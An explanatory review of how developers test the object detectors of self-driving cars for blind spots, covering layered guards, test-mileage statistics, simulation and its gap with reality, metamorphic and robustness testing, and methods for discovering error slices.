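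Neural networks also make overlapping errors. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained networks to classify small images of objects and handwritten characters. Even the most diverse networks, which differed in training data, design and starting weights, had a correlation of close to 0.60 between their errors. Training with a loss that penalised shared errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks less accurate.

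To imitate different sensors, they gave the networks up to five flat views of the same three-dimensional digit. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but the networks still performed worse than they would have if they were independent. A real pair of sensors could do better, because these are toy images and two views of a digit have more in common than a photograph and a radar echo. The experiments still show that developers have to measure independence, because training networks separately doesn't guarantee it.

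### Layered guards and the dependability position

If developers can't establish that a learned perception system will detect everything that matters, they can try to rely on it less. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the dependability perspective in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). They argue that testing alone can't justify the very high confidence that critical systems require, so engineers also need to understand how a component works, which they can't do with learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore surround the learned software with simpler systems, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods.

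An independent guard is easiest to add when it needs no learned perception. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays within a set volume of airspace. Conventional navigation can check its position, and conventional guidance can take over if it strays, whatever the learned software does. A self-driving car has no such simple boundary, because its guard has to locate other vehicles and pedestrians.

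The guard can use the car's existing world model to check planned actions. It might, for example, apply Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping a safe distance from other road users. But such a guard can't protect a pedestrian who is missing from the model. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that safety then depends entirely on an emergency backup with its own sensing.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose three layers, modelled on nuclear power stations. A power station has a control system for normal running, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a simple shutdown system that engineers have verified to a high standard. In a car, the main system would do the driving, a second learned system would look for hazards, and conventional emergency functions would be the last resort. They give the example of an object that the main system takes for a cardboard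 box and plans to drive over. The emergency system would detect an obstruction at close range and brake hard. The middle system, which doesn't need to identify the object, could have changed lanes earlier.

The middle layer can be useful even if it isn't independent of the main system, because it reduces how often the emergency layer has to act. Suppose the main system heads for an obstacle once every 100,000 kilometres. If the middle layer handles 90% of these cases, the emergency brakes are needed once every million kilometres. If it shares many of the main system's blind spots and handles only half, they are needed once every 200,000. Passengers then get more hard stops, but the car is still safe if the emergency layer works. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using predictive perception in this arrangement, which requires only modest confidence in it. An undetected red car would be less dangerous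 there than in a design that relies on prediction error alone.

### Doubts about guards

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge weaknesses in their own proposal. Strong assurance is feasible for emergency braking under narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But forward collisions are only one of many hazards. A study they cite sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and a self-driving car may fail in ways that human drivers don't. Sudden braking is also a poor response to some hazards and can cause a rear-end collision.

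A sensitive guard may raise a false alarm and brake for an obstacle that the main system could safely steer around. The main system then has to choose a less efficient manoeuvre to avoid triggering the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest several guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, with a selector to switch between them. Radar with emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while a guard for motorways could look further ahead and reduce speed gently. However, the selector would probably need machine learning too, and if it misclassified the conditions, it could switch off the guard that the car needed.

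They also reject simply multiplying failure rates, because they see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent at the required level, although engineers can establish modest confidence in independence and look for signs that it is absent. Developers also seem to keep finding new unusual cases, however many they collect. They cite a crash in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and doubt that any test set would have included this.

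An emergency system can have a blind spot of its own, as emergency braking did for crossing trucks in two Florida crashes. If the system is conventional software, though, engineers can read its limits in a rule or specification. They could have known before either crash that the braking system wasn't designed for crossing traffic, but they can't look up which trailers a neural network will miss.

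### The trustworthiness position

The contrary view, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the "trustworthiness perspective", is that developers can justify confidence in the learned components themselves. Developers would define what the perception system must detect, identify the hazards, assemble training data that covers them, and then test, analyse and restrict the result. Several groups working on autonomous vehicles propose something like this. Its main attraction is that good perception can recognise danger earlier than a crude guard, so the car can slow down gently instead of braking at the last moment.

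Bloomfield and Rushby object that nobody can yet provide strong assurance for such a system. Mathematical guarantees that small changes to an image won't change a network's output have so far worked only for relatively simple networks, not for the object detector of a self-driving car. Such guarantees also wouldn't establish that the output is right, because a network could meet them while labeling a trailer as sky after every small change to the image.

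*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) distinguishes "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and argues that engineers should pursue the second. But it also accepts that a guard may need AI too, to perceive its surroundings, and a longer report by the same authors says that both perspectives are needed.

How much a car can rely on simple guards depends on what they have to distinguish. A rule that brakes when hundreds of lidar points appear across the lane could stop a car for a trailer without learned perception. But at 60 metres, a small child and a large plastic bag might each return only a few points. If the guard brakes for both, the car will often brake for rubbish. To tell them apart, the guard will probably need a learned detector, which can have blind spots of its own.

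## How much a clean test record proves

If a guard needs a learned detector, its developers have to show that the detector has no dangerous blind spots of its own. The safety argument of Jha and colleagues has the same requirement, because small prediction errors are good evidence only after testing has ruled out consistent misses. Showing this depends in both cases on how much developers can learn from tests before release.

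### What an average hides

If recumbent bicycles make up 1 in 10,000 objects on the road, a detector that misses every recumbent and nothing else still finds 99.99% of all objects. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 objects at random in each frame gets the same score, but it rarely misses the same object for long, so the tracker can fill the gaps. The first detector misses a recumbent in every frame until the car passes or hits it.

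That detector may even score 100%, because a random sample of 10,000 objects has a 37% chance of containing no recumbents (0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37).

Developers can score each kind of object separately, but they can score recumbents this way only if someone has thought to label them as a separate kind. These scores would also describe only the detector. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that strong benchmark results for one model do not show that the whole system behaves correctly, because information can change or get lost between the sensors and the planner. For example, a strict tracker may never list an object that the detector reports only occasionally.

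### 300 encounters with one kind

Now say the testers do have recumbents in their test, and the detector finds all of them. If it misses any given recumbent with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

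After 300 encounters with recumbents and no misses, the 95% upper bound on the detector's miss rate is about 3/300, or 1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A detector that missed 1% of recumbents would have about a 5% chance of a clean record over those 300 encounters. If it misses one recumbent during the test, the testers need 473 encounters in total to claim the same 1% bound.

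Independent test cases are hard to get. Thirty seconds of video at ten frames a second contains 300 images of one rider, but the images are so alike that together they provide little more evidence than a single encounter. Even 300 different riders filmed at noon provide little evidence about how the system performs at dusk.

If testers drive at random and one in every 10,000 objects they encounter is a recumbent, they must encounter about 3 million objects to see 300 recumbents. At 100 objects per mile, an assumed figure for fairly busy roads, that takes 30,000 miles of driving. Ten cars averaging 25 miles per hour for eight hours a day would cover that distance in 15 days.

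A perfect record over all 3 million objects would prove much more. It would limit the overall miss rate to one in a million, so the kinds of object that the detector always misses, including any that nobody had thought of, could together make up no more than about that fraction of objects. Current detectors miss far more than this. Even the lidar labeller of Fan and colleagues, which can use later frames, missed about 0.5% of labelled vehicles.

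A detector that misses 1% of ordinary objects would produce about 30,000 misses in the same test, and only 300 would be recumbents. A person who spent ten seconds on each miss could sort them all in about 83 hours, and the recumbents would then stand out. However, the list of misses would include only objects that somebody had labelled.

### Miles for one kind and miles for overall safety

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to deaths. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years. If there are some deaths, estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles,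 or 400 years with the same fleet.

Testing for blindness to recumbents takes roughly 1/9,000 of the 275 million miles, because a car encounters recumbents far more often than it has a fatal crash. This advantage disappears for a kind that turns up once in 100 million objects, because 300 random encounters would require 30 billion objects, or 300 million miles at 100 objects per mile.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009. Its successor, Waymo, has since passed 200 million miles, so the RAND figure now seems achievable for a large operator. But a fleet accumulates those miles over many software versions, and *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that software changes can require new evidence. Retraining a detector may remove one blind spot and introduce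 another. The miles also came largely from public service, so most of them don't count as testing before release.

Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that a system that has run for n hours without a failure has about a 50% chance of running another n hours without one, given no other information. Suppose a company tests its software for 100,000 hours without a failure, then sells 10,000 cars that are each driven for an hour a day. The fleet will drive another 100,000 hours in its first ten days, and the rule gives it about a 50% chance of doing so without a failure.

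A clean test record supports a stronger prediction when engineers understand the design, as they can with a conventional system. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure after n clean hours. Nobody understands a learned detector well enough to make this prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that testers must draw cases at random from the conditions of real use and judge every result correctly. They consider this very demanding even for failure rates around 1 in 1,000.

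### Comparing the system's model with a simulated world

Jha and colleagues propose a test that can find blind spots without human labels or real crashes. Developers generate a simulated world, so they know the ground truth from the start. They render this world as the images a camera would record there, feed the images to the perception system, and compare the world model it builds with the simulated world. If the simulated road has 40 cars, six of them red, and the system's model contains only the other 34, the comparison reveals a blindness to red cars that prediction error could not reveal.

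They suggest that "a few million miles" of this, in representative scenarios with some rain and fog, could provide reasonable assurance that there are no systemic faults, because such faults are broad and persistent. Companies that collect miles on the road need far more driving because they are also looking for exceptionally rare events.

A rough calculation supports Jha and colleagues, who give none themselves. Exposing a blind spot takes only a few encounters, far fewer than the 300 needed to show that a miss rate is at most 1%. A detector that misses half of all recumbents has a 3% chance of detecting five in a row. Three million simulated miles at 100 objects per mile contain 300 million objects, so even a type of object that makes up one in ten million appears about 30 times.

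Developers can also make rare kinds common in the simulator. To test 1,000 kinds of object from ten angles, in ten kinds of light and at five distances, with ten repeats of each combination, they need 5 million encounters, or 50,000 simulated miles. This should expose even a narrow fault, such as missing one type of trailer only from the side and only at dusk. On real roads, testers might wait years for that combination. (The overall score from such a test says nothing about how often the detector misses objects on a real road, since the mix of objects is deliberately unrealistic.)

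Mileage is therefore not the main obstacle. The test is only as good as the simulator's contents and its images.

### Objects that nobody put in

A conventional simulator places objects from a library. If the library has no overturned truck, the simulation never tests whether the detector can find one, even over a hundred million more miles. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that repeating simulations can reduce sampling uncertainty but does not eliminate systematic modelling errors. Automated search can look for the hardest scenes that the library allows, but it also can't test objects the library lacks.

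The simulator's object library may well have the same gaps as the training data, because the same company often decides which objects annotators label and which ones artists model. If nobody at the company thinks of recumbent bicycles as a separate category, the detector doesn't learn to find them and the simulated tests don't include them.

One remedy is to build simulated scenes from real evidence. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality in testing driving systems, and 28 of them rebuilt scenes or behaviour from sources such as driving recordings, maps and crash reports. Crash reports can add objects that designers would not have thought of, but only after a crash. Driving recordings are available before a crash, but if software rebuilds a scene from its own detections, the scene will leave out whatever the detector missed.

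### Rendered images and real ones

Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false confidence if the system passes in simulation but fails on the road, and false alarms if the system fails only in simulation. A rendered trailer with a crisp dark outline against the sky could create false confidence, because a real trailer may have hardly any outline on a hazy day.

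Several recent experiments show that detectors respond differently to synthetic and real images. *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition* (2026) describes a detector for factory parts that was trained only on synthetic images. It missed 1.5% of objects in synthetic test images and 24.5% in real ones. False detections rose much less, from 0.5% of its reports to 2.6%. The labels for the real images had no boxes, so the two tests were scored slightly differently. Anyone who checked only this detector's reports would have thought it almost as good on real images.

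*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports another industrial test, in which a detector trained on renderings of 30 kinds of object scored 0.61 out of 1 on real images. After further training on 50 real images, it scored 0.74.

The results from traffic are similar. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) tested detectors for event cameras, which register changes in brightness. Detectors trained only on data from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, performed poorly on real data, and improved almost in proportion to the share of real data in their training. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a review of datasets for vehicles that share sensor data, cites a drop of up to 40% in average precision between a simulated dataset and a real one. Some of that drop probably came from positioning errors and communication delays,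 which are unrelated to how an image looks. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) lists lighting, texture, object shape and partly hidden objects among the factors that affect how well detectors transfer.

All these detectors were trained on synthetic data and then tested on real data. Jha and colleagues propose roughly the reverse, testing a detector meant for real roads on rendered ones. The detector might do worse in simulation than on the road, which would waste engineers' time but put nobody in danger. It is more worrying if a company trains its detector partly on images from the simulator it also uses for testing, because the detector can then learn how that simulator draws a trailer and pass the test without being able to find a real one.

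Some evidence also supports simulation. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes a system that interprets scenes inside a car. Researchers recreated rendered scenes in a real vehicle to make 53 pairs of images, and the system's results on the two versions agreed 89% of the time. In simulation, the system could overlook a black belt because of similar colours nearby.

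However, an agreement rate counts shared successes and shared failures together. If, in 100 comparisons, the system were right in both simulation and reality 88 times, wrong in both once, and right only in simulation 11 times, the agreement rate would be 89%, but the simulation would have revealed only one of the 12 real failures. These numbers are invented, and in most of the actual disagreements the system may instead have been wrong only in simulation. Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers who run paired tests in simulation and reality to report the two kinds of disagreement separately.

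Even correct results on both a real driving scene and its synthetic counterpart can mislead. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared which parts of the two images a network relies on. They altered each image as little as possible until the network's output shifted by a set amount, treated the altered pixels as a map of what the network relied on, and compared the two maps.

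They did this with three networks, one that steers, one that marks the drivable road and one that marks lane lines. Similarity in outputs correlated at most weakly and inconsistently with similarity in evidence. In a separate check, the researchers planted a known difference in the evidence, which their method detected and a comparison of outputs did not. None of the three networks was an object detector, and the results cover one small set of scenes. But a detector could plausibly also produce similar outputs from different evidence, for instance by finding rendered trailers from a shadow that the simulator always draws beneath them.

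### Can a learned simulator produce something new?

A learned simulator generates artificial driving scenes with a network trained on recorded images, so its textures and light can look more realistic than those of a conventional simulator. It also doesn't need an artist to model every object, which raises the hope that it could produce kinds of object nobody thought to include.

Safaei and colleagues tested synthetic images from ten learned generators. Each image was a counterpart of an existing scene, so their results don't show whether a generator can add a new kind of object. The other experiments described here don't measure this either, and the question remains open.

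A generator trained to imitate recordings should produce common scenes often and rare ones rarely. There is no particular reason to expect it to produce a kind of object that the recordings lack. It may still combine things it has learned separately, such as a truck and an object lying on its side. A generator built on a general image model may also have learned about overturned trucks from news photographs. A developer can then request one, but anyone who knows to request it could also have added it to a conventional library.

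The DriveDreamer-RSI results are a reason for caution because regenerating its whole training set did little to improve performance on the object types with the fewest labels.

Learned simulators also weaken the main advantage of the test that Jha and colleagues propose, because the generated image may not match the list of what it should contain. If a developer asks for an overturned truck and the generator draws an upright one, a detector that finds the truck is wrongly credited with detecting an overturned one. If the generator draws an empty road, a detector that correctly reports nothing is marked as having missed the truck. The images therefore need to be checked, and a network used to check them may have blind spots too.

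### Estimating what nobody has met yet

Testers can estimate how much they have not yet encountered from the number of kinds they have met exactly once. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea. In its simplest form,

probability that the next object is of a new kind ≈ kinds met exactly once / objects met

For example, suppose testers drive at random, record a million objects and sort them into kinds. If 50 of those kinds appear only once, about 50 in a million objects on the road, or 1 in 20,000, belong to kinds the testers have never seen. At 100 objects per mile, a car would meet one about every 200 miles.

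This works because an object's kind is new to the rest of the record only if the record contains no others like it, which is true of just 50 of the million objects. So if the last object had been any one of the million, its kind would have been new in 50 cases.

Detectors find many objects unlike those in their training data, so a new kind of object isn't necessarily a blind spot. Testers can better estimate how often the detector will meet a blind spot by checking how many of the 50 it missed, as long as it hasn't trained on them. If it missed four, about four in a million objects will be of a new kind that it misses, or one every 2,500 miles. With only four cases, the true rate could easily be twice as high.

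The estimate also helps to judge whether more driving is worthwhile. Take the hypothetical road from the discussion of fleet data, where 100 unusual kinds each appear once in a million hours, 1,000 kinds once in ten million hours and 10,000 kinds once in a hundred million. On average, testers would find the following:

| Hours of driving | Unusual kinds met exactly once | Hours until the next new kind, on average |
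|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 226 | 4,400 |
| 10 million | 1,273 | 7,900 |
| 100 million | 3,679 | 27,000 |

The first tenfold increase in driving reduces the rate at which new kinds turn up by less than half. The rate may fall faster on real roads, and testers can check this by counting the new kinds they find as driving accumulates.

To get a reliable count, testers need people or other sensors to find the objects, because a record built from the detector's own output would omit any in a blind spot. They also have to decide which objects count as the same kind. If all trucks are one kind, an overturned truck is not new, but if every combination of colour, angle and light is a separate kind, almost every truck is new. A sensible rule would separate objects that a detector might treat differently, but it is hard to know in advance which those are.

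Roads change as well. A new type of delivery robot can appear the week after the count ends.

If a conventional simulator's library holds 400 kinds, each will eventually appear more than once, and the method's estimate will fall to zero. This reassuring result is correct for the simulated world, which has nothing new left to encounter, but it provides no information about real roads.

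## Tests that search for kinds of objects a detector misses

In random driving, a detector mostly encounters objects it already finds. Developers can search for misses directly, for example by altering recorded scenes or by steering a simulator towards scenes where the detector fails. This can expose a fault with far fewer scenes than random sampling, but it usually gives no estimate of how often the fault will matter on the road.

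### Changes that should make no difference

Testers normally need ground truth to tell whether a detector has missed something. Metamorphic testing avoids the need to label scenes by comparing the detector's outputs for two versions of the same scene. Testers choose a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding a little dust to the air beside the road. If the detector reports a pedestrian before the change but not after it, one of the two outputs must be wrong.

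In 2018, researchers tried this on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's lidar software is supposed to discard all points outside the drivable area and then look for obstacles in the rest. A few extra points outside that area should therefore never make an obstacle inside it disappear. The researchers took 1,000 recorded frames, most with more than 100,000 points each, scattered extra points at random outside the drivable area, and counted the obstacles before and after. They did this three times:

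| Extra points per frame | Frames with fewer obstacles afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, adding ten points made a pedestrian disappear from the output. The researchers reported the fault to Baidu eight days before the Tempe crash, which involved different software. Baidu confirmed the fault.

The count is a crude measure because the total stayed the same, and the frame passed, if the software lost a pedestrian but drew a false box somewhere else. The total could also fall without a miss, for instance if a false detection disappeared. The experiment left out the tracker, which might have filled in many of the missed detections.

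*LiRTest* later applied geometric changes and simulated weather to lidar scans. In *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues brightened one region of a camera scene and got inconsistent obstacle detections in both single frames and sequences.

Most of these tests reveal unstable detection rather than blind spots. A detector that never reports recumbent bicycles passes, because its output is empty both before and after the input is changed.

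Testers also have to be right that the change is harmless. In a simulated drone test, researchers mistakenly rotated everything around the drone except the sun. In some orientations, a shadow then fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The researchers had intended a neutral change, but their mistake exposed a real weakness in the drone's vision system.

### Mild blur and haze

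Robustness testing degrades images slightly and measures how much worse the software performs. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced such a benchmark for image classifiers. Unlike a classifier, which has to label every image, a detector can report nothing when shown a blurred pedestrian.

Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, tested several systems that detect people. Haze hides distant things more than near ones, so a filter that fades the whole image evenly isn't realistic. They therefore used stereo images, which contain information about distance, to simulate haze and poor focus. In the usual formula for haze, a point at distance d gets the brightness

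t × its own brightness + (1 − t) × the brightness of the haze, with t = exp(−βd)

where β is larger for thicker haze. Take a trailer with a brightness of 190 against sky and haze at 200. If t is 0.5 at the trailer's distance, its brightness rises to 195, and a difference of ten levels shrinks to five.

Pezzementi and colleagues found cases in which a barely perceptible change to an image made a detector's performance collapse. They measured this by calculating how far they would have to lower the detector's cut-off to keep detecting a particular person, and how many false detections per image the lower cut-off would cause. In the worst examples for one detector, moderate blur or haze raised the number of false detections per image by three to five orders of magnitude. For example, a rate of one per 10,000 images would rise to between one per ten images and ten per image. These images had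 the largest increases, so they show how badly the detector can fail but not how often.

The same comparison works on unlabelled video. Ansys' *Autonomous Safety in Sight* (2020) describes a commercial tool based on software from Edge Case Research, a company co-founded by Philip Koopman, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper. The tool runs a detector on the original video and on a slightly blurred or sharpened copy, then marks every detection that weakens or disappears. Analysts tag the marked objects with possible causes, such as glare or a leafy background, and check whether the detector consistently fails on, for example, stop signs in front of trees. Ansys estimates that labelling one hour of driving video takes about 800 hours of human work, so the tool saves a lot of time if people need to check only the marked frames.

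According to the same article, a detector that had repeatedly found pedestrians on a city street missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest because its training data contained nothing like the vest. Ansys, which sells the tool, gives no test data, so the explanation is hard to check. But the general claim is plausible. Koopman (2026) lists "people dressed in yellow" as an example of a common object with a novel attribute, and the insurance industry's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) suggests that such clothing can hide people from some emergency braking systems.

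Koopman defines an edge case as anything that training has not covered well enough, even if engineers think it is common. By that definition, a person in a yellow vest can be an edge case even though nobody would put one on a list of strange objects.

Testers still have to decide how much degradation a detector should withstand. Some researchers propose that it should cope with any change that doesn't stop people from recognising the object. Deliberate attacks, in which someone alters a scene to fool a detector, are a separate security problem.

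When a detector loses an object in a recorded image, the error may not affect how the car drives. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) cites earlier findings that testing perception on recorded data is inadequate to reveal failures of the whole system. In a recording, the detector's mistakes can't change where the car goes next. RichardWebster and Veenhuis, in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, treat artificial degradation as a complement to field data, useful for finding where a model is most fragile.

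### Sorting labelled errors into groups

If developers have labelled data, they can run the detector on it and look for something the misses have in common. Researchers call this slice discovery. A slice is a group of examples that share a describable feature, and it counts as an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a set amount.

Older methods group images that lie close together in a network's internal representation, or tag images with words such as "night" and "truck" and look for combinations of tags with many errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *GH-ESD* that tags can't easily express relations such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck". Their method, developed at Apple, uses sentences instead. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground.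 Another model describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features in these descriptions into more conditions. A vision-language model then scores from 0 to 1 how well each object fits each condition.

The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. Suppose the detector misses 10% of bicycles that score about 0.6 for "partly hidden by a person" and 50% of those that score about 0.9. The slope is 0.4 / 0.3, or about 1.3, well above the default threshold of 0.2. In the Apple team's tests, "very distant cars" failed this check because the errors showed no consistent trend, while "cars severely hidden by trees" had too few examples to tell. The method uses the steepest slope it finds over many small sets of objects, so the result can be due to chance, but a stricter statistical test performed about equally well (an F1 score of 0.78,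 against 0.77 for the steepest slope).

To evaluate GH-ESD, the team ran four detectors and a segmentation network on more than 12,000 public images. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 42 groups, 21 of them for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to the groups. The main score, precision at ten, is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked examples for a group that belong to that group. GH-ESD scored 0.73 on the detection groups, and the best rival, HiBug2, scored 0.63. On misses alone, the scores were 0.79 and 0.72.

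These scores are probably higher than either method would achieve on a company's own data. For every object outside the defined groups, the researchers replaced the detector's output with the correct answer, so the methods had no unrelated errors to sort through.

GH-ESD scored 0.62 when it used only the language model's list of likely difficulties, and 0.21 when it used only conditions derived from the images. A language model could therefore suggest most of what the method recovered before anyone had examined the data. This is useful for a development team that has forgotten to test bicycles at night, but it gives less reason to expect the method to find a blind spot that nobody has written about.

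Finding a group of objects that a detector misses can make the problem easier to fix. The team retrained a detector that did badly on bicycles partly hidden by people. Retraining on all the bicycle images raised average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while giving more weight to images in which people partly hid the bicycles raised it to 33.6.

### Planting a blind spot and trying to recover it

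Nobody has a complete list of a real detector's blind spots, so it is hard to tell how many a search method has missed. Researchers can get around this by testing methods on models whose blind spots they created themselves. In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) used artificial images to train classifiers with known blind spots, then measured how well different methods found them. Performance depended on factors such as the number of blind spots in the model and the features that defined them. Their own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the network's representation of the images to two dimensions, and it matched or beat earlier methods in many cases.

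More recent comparisons plant a misleading association. For example, if 95% of the training pictures of one animal show it on grass, a classifier may come to rely on the grass and fail when the animal is on snow. The Apple team ran such a test on NICO++, a collection of pictures of familiar things in different settings, with three strengths of association. Their results, given as precision at ten, include three earlier methods:

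| Method and year | 75% association | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, 2022 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| FACTS, 2023 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ViG-FACTS, 2024 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| GH-ESD, 2025 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

With Domino, an average of only two or three of the top ten pictures belonged to the planted group, and a person would struggle to work out what the ten had in common. With the newest methods, six or seven belong to it. The large gain came between 2022 and 2023, and progress since has been modest. On Waterbirds, an easier test that pairs birds with the wrong backgrounds, several methods score a perfect 1.00, so the test can no longer show which of them is better.

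A method could average 0.69 by scoring 0.69 on every planted group, or by scoring 1.0 on most of them and zero on the rest. The average therefore doesn't mean that the method finds 69% of blind spots.

Proposing more groups also tends to raise a method's score, because the score uses the best match for each planted group. In the detection test, HiBug2 proposed 3,666 groups and GH-ESD proposed 102, so this effect favoured HiBug2, the weaker method. If a planted group makes up a tenth of the images, at least one of 3,666 random sets of ten images will almost certainly contain five or more from that group. With 102 random sets, the chance is about 15%.

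Checking only the top ten images can also mislead. If the first ten images in a proposed group of 1,000 show white trailers and the rest show ordinary cars, the precision at ten is still perfect. *CB-SLICE* (2026) therefore also measures what proportion of the whole matched group belongs to the true group.

A person then has to describe the result in words, which can lose more information. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), researchers asked people to describe groups of images that an algorithm had selected. The researchers told them to write "tennis rackets with dogs" if 15 images showed tennis rackets with dogs and five showed tennis rackets with people. This rule is sensible for describing a group, but a safety engineer who applied it to 15 half-hidden pedestrians and five white trailers would not mention the trailers.

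These tests all plant blind spots in classifiers. A more informative test for road use would plant one in a detector, by deleting every label for one kind of vehicle before training, and then check whether a search finds that the detector misses that kind.

### Two searches for a missed white trailer

Suppose a detector misses white trailers against a bright sky but finds darker ones. A metamorphic test could start with a recording of a grey trailer and brighten the trailer step by step. The detector's score might fall from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0.2, at which point the detector stops drawing a box around the trailer and the test correctly fails.

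If the recording already shows a white trailer that the detector misses, brightening the trailer further doesn't change the detector's output. Darkening it would reveal the miss, because a box would then appear where there was none. Testers would have to count new boxes as well as lost ones, which the Apollo test didn't do. Someone would also have to look at the images, since a new box could be a false detection.

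Subgroup discovery would work from labels. Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled vehicles and the detector misses 400, or 4%. Forty of the vehicles are white trailers against a bright sky, and it misses 36 of those. If its other misses are spread evenly, the rates are as follows:

| Group | Vehicles | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Against a bright sky | 3,000 | 4.8% |
| White | 2,000 | 5.4% |
| Trailers | 500 | 10.6% |
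| White trailers against a bright sky | 40 | 90% |

No single tag shows how serious the problem is, so the search has to try all three together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Of HiBug2's 3,666 groups, 2,770 were combinations of three tags. If each harmless group had a 1% chance of looking suspicious, a search of 3,666 harmless groups would produce about 37 false leads.

The two methods fail under different conditions:

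| Detector and labels | Darkening the trailer | Subgroup discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Misses only white trailers, which have labels | Reveals the miss | Reveals it, given enough examples |
| Misses only white trailers, which have no labels | Reveals the miss | Records no errors to group |
| Misses all side-on trailers, which have labels | Changes nothing | Reveals it, given enough examples |
| Misses all side-on trailers, which have no labels | Changes nothing | Records no errors to group |

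If annotators and detector both ignore side-on trailers, neither search helps, though a simulated trailer could still expose the miss.

### Steering a simulator towards failure

In a simulator, testers can control the trailer's colour, angle and distance, the height of the sun and the density of the haze. With ten values for each of these five settings, there are 100,000 possible scenes. Instead of running them all, testers can start from one scene, try all ten values of one setting, keep the value that gives the lowest detector score, and then do the same for the next setting. One round through the five settings takes 50 simulations, and a few rounds may be enough to find a scene where the detector fails.

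This search works if the score falls gradually as the scene gets harder. If the detector gives the trailer 0.9 in every scene except the one where it fails, the scores don't show which scenes are closer to the failure, and the search does no better than chance. A broad blind spot needs no search because testing one trailer reveals it.

Tech Brew (2026) reports that developers of self-driving cars use AI-enabled simulations to create plausible training scenarios, such as dangerous weather or broken traffic equipment. A search for failures also uses the results of earlier scenes to choose which scenes to try next.

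Random scenes can also be useful if testers can discard unfair ones, such as a simulated pedestrian appearing two metres in front of a fast car. In *Metamorphic Fuzz Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Han and Zhou (2020) exposed the Apollo driving system to unexpected situations and used metamorphic relations to separate genuine failures from false alarms. They recorded a genuine failure rate of 3.7%, and the Apollo team confirmed some of the failures. That rate applies to the whole driving system in artificial situations, so it doesn't measure how often the detector misses objects or how often the system would fail on real roads.

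A search that targets likely failures deliberately produces more of them than ordinary driving would. If it tests a combination of object and conditions 1,000 times as often as the combination occurs on the road, testers can correct for this by counting each failure as a thousandth of one. To do this, they need to know how common the combination is, which is difficult for something as specific as a white trailer seen side-on under a bright sky.

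Rendering images is slow, so some researchers replace the camera and detector with a statistical model of the detector's errors. Course slides from the University of Edinburgh (2025) cite work by Innes and Ramamoorthy that samples adaptively from such a model to test for rare safety violations. This can show whether a particular perception error, such as missing a trailer for half a second, would lead to a crash. But an error model built from recorded misses won't include a kind of miss that nobody has recorded.

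### Collections of rare road objects

The most direct test, which needs no second model, is to show the detector labelled pictures of unusual objects, such as those in LostAndFound or the sets that Montoya and colleagues used.

Zhang and colleagues at Apple mention two more collections, Fishyscapes, which tests whether networks recognise anomalies, and COCO-O, which tests detectors on images that differ from their usual training data. They point out that neither labels systematic groups of failures. A low score on such a collection shows that a detector has trouble with unfamiliar input, but testers must sort the failures themselves to find out which kinds of object cause them.

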